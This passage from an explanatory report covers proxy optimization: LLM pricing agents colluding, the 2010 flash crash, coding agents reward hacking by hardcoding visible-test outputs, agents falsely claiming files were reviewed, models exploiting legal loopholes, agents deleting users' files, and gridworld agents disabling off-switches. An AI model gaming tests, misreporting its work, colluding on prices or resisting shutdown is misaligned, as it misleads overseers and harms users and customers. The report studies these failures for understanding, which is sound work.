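| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
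| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. The average index was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models seems to have mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest starting price of the four, and markets that paired it with Claude or DeepSeek settled at higher profits than the average of the two models' single-model markets. But with only 20 runs of each mix, no pair's difference was significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The market with one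 of each model was clearly more competitive by some of the tests.

The profit-gain index is itself an imperfect proxy. The four GPT sellers' average price was far above the monopoly price, yet their negative score looks like fierce competition. In most runs, high prices drove away so many customers that profits fell below the competitive level. Similarly, in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement. A regulator who watched only profits would have missed the high prices in both cases.

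When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices up but DeepSeek gained more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, while DeepSeek's profit-gain index was 87%, against 59% for Gemini. Lee points out that this would complicate any law that assigned blame to the firm that led prices up or the firm that profited.

Punishment seems to explain less here than it did for Q-learning. After the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival had newly undercut it, and Claude only 18%. Yet a seller that dropped to 1.50 while three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a period. High prices in these markets may have lasted partly because the models didn't search for profitable cuts. If so, a more capable model could lower prices by undercutting its rivals, or could learn to earn more by staying just below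 a high price, as DeepSeek did.

Lee used one prompt and models that did little or no reasoning before each answer, and expects the ranking of models to be out of date soon. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that real firms also differ in their prompts, their information and how often they update their software, none of which Lee varied. Instructions may not reliably prevent collusion. Lee cites an experiment on models that chose how much to produce, in which a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

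### The crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can cause trouble even if they don't learn. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary.

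The findings focus on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Markets were already nervous about European government debt, and the value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. The report gives this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.
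2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these. The volume of trading rose, so the selling program sold faster. The price fell by about 3%.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.
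5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

The fund group presumably wanted to sell without depressing the price. It used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, which is normally sensible because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. The program measured volume accurately, so the flaw was in the specification. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass another 10,000 contracts among themselves in the first minute, the program sells 1,800 instead, although no new buyer has arrived.

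The program's own sales also counted towards volume, but this alone could not have made its selling keep growing, because each contract sold would lead it to sell only 0.09 more. For its sales to grow every minute, other traders had to react strongly enough that each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. Nobody retrained the program, but this is still a closed loop because its sales changed the volume that determined its next sales.

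In an earlier sale, the same fund group had combined manual trading with programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the program sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

### Who caused it?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed the emphasis on this one seller. It said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the low point. More than half of the seller's sales came while prices were rising again. Many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, although the report named nobody. The firm also denied that its trades had disrupted the market, and pointed out in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the price had rallied during its trade.

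Although their interpretation is disputed, these figures mostly agree with the report, which found that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The program's small share of sales in the final minutes doesn't rule it out as a cause, because fast traders were then selling some contracts they had bought from it earlier. The report also found that in the 13 minutes to 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which is fewer than the program sold.

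But the figure of 5% is evidence that the program did not drive the fall to the end. It was aiming for 9% of volume, so its sales seem to have lagged behind a surge that other traders created. Other sellers might have set off a similar fall in a market with so few buyers, though this can't be tested. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". The most defensible reading is that the program was an important trigger, while thin markets and other traders' reactions turned a large sale into a crash.

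The damage spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, and some shares had no serious offers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The SEC and the exchanges introduced a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause interrupts the loop long enough for real buyers to return, but it doesn't correct a program that uses volume to judge how much it can sell.

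### Traders that learn

The slow learning in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would matter less in finance, where millions of trades can take place within days or even hours. But Calvano and colleagues caution that their model doesn't describe financial markets, which need a different model of supply and demand.

Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, economists at the Wharton School, have worked on that problem. A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced can profit by buying it, but each purchase pushes the price closer to what the asset is worth. Suppose an asset is worth $110, its price starts at $100, and each unit bought raises the price by $1. Two informed traders who compete will each buy about 3.3 units, which takes the price to about $106.70 and earns each of them about $11. If they hold back and buy 2.5 units each, they earn $12.50 each, but the price stops at $105, which leaves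 everyone else with a less accurate price.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated informed traders that used reinforcement learning. The traders learned to earn more than competitive profits without communicating, and prices became less informative. Sometimes the traders kept profits high by punishing aggressive trading. In other cases, a few unlucky early losses led them to avoid aggressive trading altogether, even without a threat of punishment.

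Dou and Goldstein's later work concerns investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these trend followers. In an invented example, speculators buy an asset worth $100 until its price reaches $103. Trend followers then buy, which raises the price to $108, and the speculators sell to them before it falls back. Coordination makes the scheme more profitable because one speculator may be too small to start the rise, and several could spoil it if some sold early.

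This research shows what AI traders could do, but it is not evidence that they have manipulated a real market. If they did manipulate one, the trading pauses introduced after 2010 might interrupt a sudden rise or fall in prices. The pauses would not stop traders from quietly holding back on trades, because prices that stay slightly wrong don't move fast enough to trigger a pause.

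## AI agents that work towards a score

The language models in Lee's pricing experiment changed their prices without retraining, because each one read a table of recent results before choosing its next price. AI agents that write software or run websites often work in a similar way. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run programs. It makes a change, runs a test, reads the result and tries again, sometimes a hundred times before anyone looks at the work.

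### How the score shapes the work

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that converts dates from one format to another, and supplies ten tests. The agent's first version passes seven. The agent reads the three failures and adds a special rule for each of those dates. All ten tests now pass, but the program still gets other dates wrong.

The model's weights stay the same during this task, but its context (the text it reads before each step) comes to include its earlier attempts and their results. Many systems also have an outer program that saves each version and sends the agent back to the one with the highest score. Both processes favour whatever passes the tests, including code that passes for the wrong reason. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for this behaviour in models that write code over several turns.

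Agents can also learn shortcuts from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen nothing.

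Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat shortcuts that earn reward. Suppose a training task is so hard that none of a hundred attempts solves it, but two pass by writing the expected answers into the code. Only those two get rewarded, so training changes the model's weights in a way that makes it more likely to take the same shortcut on tasks it has never seen.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks led to reward hacking in all four models tested. Instructions against reward hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. The researchers had given the models information about the testing environment, so the experiment is better evidence of how training reinforces a known shortcut than of how often models discover one.

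The evidence is mixed on whether models that learn to cheat in training also learn to misbehave in other ways. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports the opposite for two open models trained on a large set of coding tasks that were easy to cheat on.

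### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks, which range from a small file parser to an operating system. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. It never sees the second set, which tests the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test uses all three in one query.

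The specification also requires these combinations, so the difference between the two scores reflects requirements that the visible tests don't measure. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code handled each kind of request separately, and the parts could not share the information that a combined request needed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, while the hidden scores did. Models that did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had larger gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest models had some gap. The largest gap also grew with the length of the reference solution, from 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code to 100 points on those with more than 25,000.

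According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. That figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not for a typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

None of the three search methods was reliably safer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap when it always kept the version with the best visible score so far, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest when it explored several branches at once. Extra steps did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

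In one run, Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An early version was a real compiler and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained a table of the correct outputs for the visible tests, which the agent got by running the tests through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program selected it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

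Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together, or from unusual cases the agent had missed. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming, which seems too strong, because an agent could also fail the hidden tests for lack of skill. The gap is better evidence of how much a visible score overstates quality. A small gap doesn't always mean the program is good, since a program that does nothing fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

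### More steps, fewer real gains

The same four researchers had earlier followed this divergence step by step in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The two studies therefore aren't independent evidence.

The agents worked on two kinds of task for 100 steps each. In 43 tasks, they tried to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was how fast a whole AI model trained using the program. The other ten tasks were problems such as scheduling and packing. Their visible score was based on a few cases, and their hidden score on the full set. The study counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't.

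By that definition, 73.8% of the graphics-chip runs and 46.8% of the others were reward hacking. These were the rates without any attempt to reduce it:

| Model | Graphics-chip tasks | Scheduling, packing and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The model with the lowest rate on one kind of task had the highest rate on the other, so the results don't support a general ranking.

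On the graphics-chip tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Apparently, the agents made most of the real improvements in the early steps, and their later changes increasingly raised only the visible score.

Some of these runs may have produced real speedups but still missed the goal of noticeably faster training. If a program takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5% of the total, which ordinary variation between measurements could hide.

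The researchers also had the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking. When it did so after every improvement in the visible score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on graphics-chip tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other tasks. Reviews at random steps helped on the graphics-chip tasks when each step had a 15% chance of a review, but not when the chance was 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason for that pattern, so luck may explain part of the benefit.

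### Agents that judge their own progress

Some agents have no test to run and decide for themselves whether their work has improved. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to get more people to sign up on a website. A separate program, which the agent could not access, simulated the visitors and counted signups.

The agent proposed one change per round for six rounds. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change and ran each three times. The site began with an average of 33.3 signups.

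| Who or what decided | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Real improvements rejected | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run, it removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the front page, which raised signups from 33 to 104 in three rounds. It then spent three rounds on standard marketing ideas such as a customer testimonial, and signups fell to 91.

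The stronger model read the full pages and the changes, but nothing in them showed how the visitors would respond. It did much better in a second task, where success meant meeting five written requirements, such as a form with exactly three steps. It accepted no useless changes in that task, while half of the changes the agent accepted by itself achieved nothing. *EvilGenie* (2025) similarly found that a model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating in code, where the judge can see the evidence.

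The outside check seems to have helped mainly by blocking bad changes. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, not how many signups it produced, the final average was 110, close to the 113 with full information.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulated visitors responded to only four features of the site. The outside check had a perfect record by definition, because it accepted a change only if signups rose. Signups are also a proxy. When the agent removed email verification, signups rose, but the stronger model rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts, and a real business might well have done the same.

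Park and Choi saw a similar problem in a real web service that agents ran for about six weeks. The agents approved all 57 rounds they evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After an outside check of real results replaced the agents' own verdict, the agents switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single case with no comparison group.

Agents' reports to users can be just as unreliable. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 agents reviewed collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Runs in which the agent overstated its coverage missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which it covered every file.

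### Loopholes in laws and contracts

Like software tests, laws and contracts set measurable conditions and leave part of their purpose unwritten. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to score well under such rules would learn to obey their wording while defeating their purpose, which would be a specification gap.

They built 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack. Of these, 32 reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes to fictional worlds. Training works as follows:

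1. The model reads the rules and the scoring scheme, then writes six plans for getting a high score. Nothing in the prompt asks for loopholes.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects from written assumptions, and calculates a score.
3. Training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely.
4. Gemini writes a patch, or new rule, against each successful exploit. The next prompt includes it, and plans that break it earn nothing.

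After ten rounds, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the known loopholes the model had found. They compared this with the results of three methods that used the same number of plans but never changed the model's weights. Evolutionary search, one of the three, repeatedly combines and alters the best plans.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
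| All plans in one batch | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Reinforcement learning came out ahead only on the real regulations. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had less to gain on the invented systems because each centres on a planted loophole, and there is little left to find after that. The model may also have relied partly on memory for the real regulations, since their loopholes are publicly documented and the untrained model found more than half of them in one batch.

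What the model learned carried over to other rules. The best saved version of the model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in each invented set than a model trained on that set. Choosing the best version afterwards probably exaggerates the advantage.

Patching made the exploits less rewarding but did not stop the model from looking for more. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. The best score came in the first half of training each time, but the model kept finding loopholes, between 12 and 65 per system. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so later plans did much the same thing in the language of compliance. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first success but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

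The percentages in the table come from an automated judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, which classified whether a plan exploited the loophole that a real reform had closed. To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and reforms. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The judge matched the final human labels on 93 pairs, so its errors are unlikely to explain much of the overall result.

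People accepted 89.8% of a sample of the actions Gemini identified in the plans, but that check doesn't establish that the plans would work outside the simulator. The effects of those actions came from the written assumptions, and a real regulator or court might respond in ways the assumptions leave out. Liu and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage.

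### Would better tests solve the problem?

There is good evidence that some of these failures come from badly built tests. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that agents hack rewards only when a task gives them a way to do so, and none of its agents did it on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which makes coding software. On one benchmark, 63% of a model's successful repairs came from looking up the published fix. Its scores dropped sharply once the researchers removed access to the answers.

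It may also help to use one score to guide an agent's work and a separate one to choose between versions of the agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote the software around their own model over successive rounds, with the two scores kept separate. Reward hacking declined over the rounds, even on a kind of task that the score used to choose between versions didn't cover, though the results don't show which rewrites were responsible.

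But closing one loophole doesn't stop agents from looking for others. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model still searched for the answer after the leaks were closed, mostly on the hardest tasks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI developer Poolside's account of its own model, reports that fixing an easy exploit exposed deeper ones that better benchmarks alone could not prevent.

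Zhao and colleagues tested the objection by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. More thorough tests seem to help when the agent has the skill but lacks the information, and to help much less when the work is too hard for it.

In a sense the objection is always true, because a test that covered the whole goal would leave nothing to exploit. But such a test would have to measure what the business gains from each visitor to the signup website, perhaps years later, or cover every purpose the lawmakers had in mind for a regulation.

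How often an agent cheats depends on the model as well as the test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran models through the same 25 scenarios, five times for each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). InternetUA reports that the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Months earlier, all five leading models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The tests differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but they suggest that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour.

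However, low rates of shortcut-taking in tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1.

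*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to examine records of 8,600 real coding sessions. It found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce, Zhang's own organisation. These rates include only what the model could recognise from the transcript, so they could miss a program that passed its tests and failed later.

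## What counts as a side effect, and how to measure it

A coding agent can finish its task and still delete somebody's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, 42% of which involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In one case, an agent installing a tool corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. The reports can't show how often this happens, because people report only the damage they notice.

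A side effect is a difference between what happened and what would have happened under a stated alternative, in something the signal does not record. Researchers call the alternative a baseline. If Y is something the signal leaves out, then

side effect on Y = Y with the system − Y under the baseline

A claim about a side effect therefore has to name both an outcome and a baseline. The effect can be good or bad.

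### What a side effect is not

Suppose a city pays a contractor for every kilometre of road that its lorries keep free of ice. The lorries spread salt, and some of it washes into nearby wells. The salt in the wells is a side effect, because the contractor's score counts only clear roads. Three other ideas are easy to confuse with it:

- **Failure to reach the goal.** The roads can be perfectly safe while the wells are ruined, or icy while the wells are clean.
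- **An externality.** Economists use this word for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price doesn't reflect. Salty wells are an externality as well as a side effect. Rust on the contractor's own lorries is only a side effect, because the contractor bears the cost. If the city adds the salt level in the wells to the contractor's score but nobody compensates the owners, the salt is still an externality but no longer a side effect.
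- **A cost knowingly accepted.** The council may have decided that safer roads were worth some salt in the wells. That salt is still a side effect, but it is one the council chose. If the contractor then doubles the dose to be sure of getting paid, nobody has accepted the extra salt.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) test agents in simulated apps and check for task completion and side effects separately. One program checks whether the agent completed its task, and another looks for seven kinds of failure. One of these is "collateral", an irreversible effect outside the task's scope, which an agent can cause even if it completes the task.

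### Where side effects come from

Side effects have at least four origins, illustrated here with invented examples:

- **Resources drawn from unmeasured work.** A clinic's booking software scores well when new patients get an early first appointment, so it gives them slots that patients needed for follow-up visits. The employee who spent all ten hours on tickets made the same kind of trade.
- **Effects on people outside the loop.** A courier firm's routing software counts parcels delivered per hour. Drivers save time by stopping in the cycle lane, and cyclists have to swerve into traffic.
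- **Lasting change in the people inside it.** Somebody who follows spoken directions for years may never learn the way around town. The navigation app records every arrival, but not what happens when the phone's battery dies.
- **Damage to the measure for everyone else who relies on it.** A shop's software asks for a review only when a customer seems pleased. If enough shops do this, nearly all of them have five stars, and shoppers can no longer use the stars to choose.

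The origin of a side effect suggests where to look for it. The clinic could find the missing follow-up visits in its own diary, but the courier firm would have to ask cyclists. Someone has to test drivers without the app to find out what they have forgotten. The damaged ratings mostly affect shoppers who may never visit the shop that helped damage those ratings.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a new robot crosses a room to fetch a parcel and leaves a 10 cm scratch on the floor. The robot it replaced would have left a 30 cm scratch. While the new robot crosses, somebody at a table eats a sandwich.

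Suppose a platform launches a new feed in January, when its users average 30 minutes of screen time after midnight. By March they average 35 minutes. With the old feed they would have averaged 38, because of a popular series that started in February. With no feed at all, they would have averaged 20 minutes, spent on other things.

| Baseline | Robot | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| The system did nothing | 10 cm more scratching | 15 minutes more |
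| The previous system stayed | 20 cm less scratching | 3 minutes less |
| The world at the start | 10 cm more scratching and a missing sandwich | 5 minutes more |

Measured against different baselines, the same feed takes 15 minutes of users' time or saves them 3, and both figures are correct. The right baseline depends on the decision. A manager choosing between the two feeds should compare the new one with the old one. A parent deciding whether a child should have the app needs to know what the child would do without it. Comparing with conditions at the start requires only an earlier measurement, but it counts everything else that changed as an effect of the system.

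The other two baselines also have problems. Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. For a feed, it's unclear what doing nothing means, since the app has to show posts in some order.

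Comparing each version of a system with the previous one can hide damage that builds up. If a platform updates its feed ten times and each update adds 2% to late-night use, every update looks almost harmless, but together they add 22%.

The previous system may also have already changed its users, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues saw political opinions shift when they switched X's algorithm on but not when they switched it off.

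A single recommendation can look good or bad depending on the baseline. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two tests for apps that suggest places to go. The first checks whether the trip is likely to be better than not going, and the second checks whether it is nearly as good as the best available alternative. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 10 to somebody but the journey takes 6 off that value, while a nearby café is worth 7 and the journey takes off only 1. Going to the restaurant leaves them 4 better off than staying at home but 2 worse off than going to the café. An app that records only whether people follow its suggestions can't detect either difference.

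### Penalties for changing the world

Since nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, some AI researchers have tried to penalise agents for changing the world in general. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(x; b)

Here x is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent should still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. But it should walk around a vase if breaking it would save only a second.

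Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states s, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the ten states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. If it breaks both, the penalty is 15/20 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot could restore the original state, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no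 reason to spare the other.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which considers goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose three auxiliary goals would be worth 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after the action. The sizes of the changes are 0, 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by 20, the total after doing nothing, gives 0.2. Multiplying by a λ of 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, gives a penalty of about 0.13.

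The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They argue this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others. For example, breaking a machine would affect every goal that needs it.

The idea was tested in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

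| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, compared with the start | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
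| AUP, compared with skipping one action | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Same, but counting only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |

The baseline explains several of these failures. One agent compared the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. The vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. It collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked the pallet to keep things as they were. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this starting-state baseline took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it.

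The off-switch test shows why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps options it would otherwise have lost, so penalizing only losses doesn't discourage the agent from doing this.

The comparison with skipping one action did best in these tests, but it has a weakness they didn't cover. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to prevent the damage. A platform that compares each update only with the last one has a similar problem, because it gets no credit for undoing earlier harm.

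### Why the penalties don't transfer easily

These experiments are several years old and used tiny worlds, and the planning agents in the table had perfect models of them. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a world described by only 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other overseers, such as smaller models.

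Side-effect penalties are also hard to apply to markets and platforms. Calculating the penalty for a new feed would require predicting what millions of people would have read, written and bought without it, including how they would have responded to each other. Where small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, Lindner and colleagues expect a strong penalty to stop the agent from acting at all. A weak penalty lets the agent act but can't be used to distinguish real harm from ordinary disturbance. Adjusting the strength by trial and error may lead directly from one problem to the other, without finding a setting that avoids both.

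The penalties also measure how much changes, regardless of whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a shop that cuts its prices reduces what its rivals can earn, but that is how competition is supposed to work. A designer could weight changes differently, but would then have to specify which changes matter, and the penalty was meant to avoid that.

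An agent may also get around a penalty by having something else do the work. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, explains that a penalty on an agent's own growing power doesn't necessarily cover a second agent it creates.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

If a platform can withhold a change from some users, it can observe what they do without it instead of having to calculate what they would have done. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies an experiment of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users.

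To reduce late-night use of its app, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day. The other 90% of users kept the ordinary ranking.

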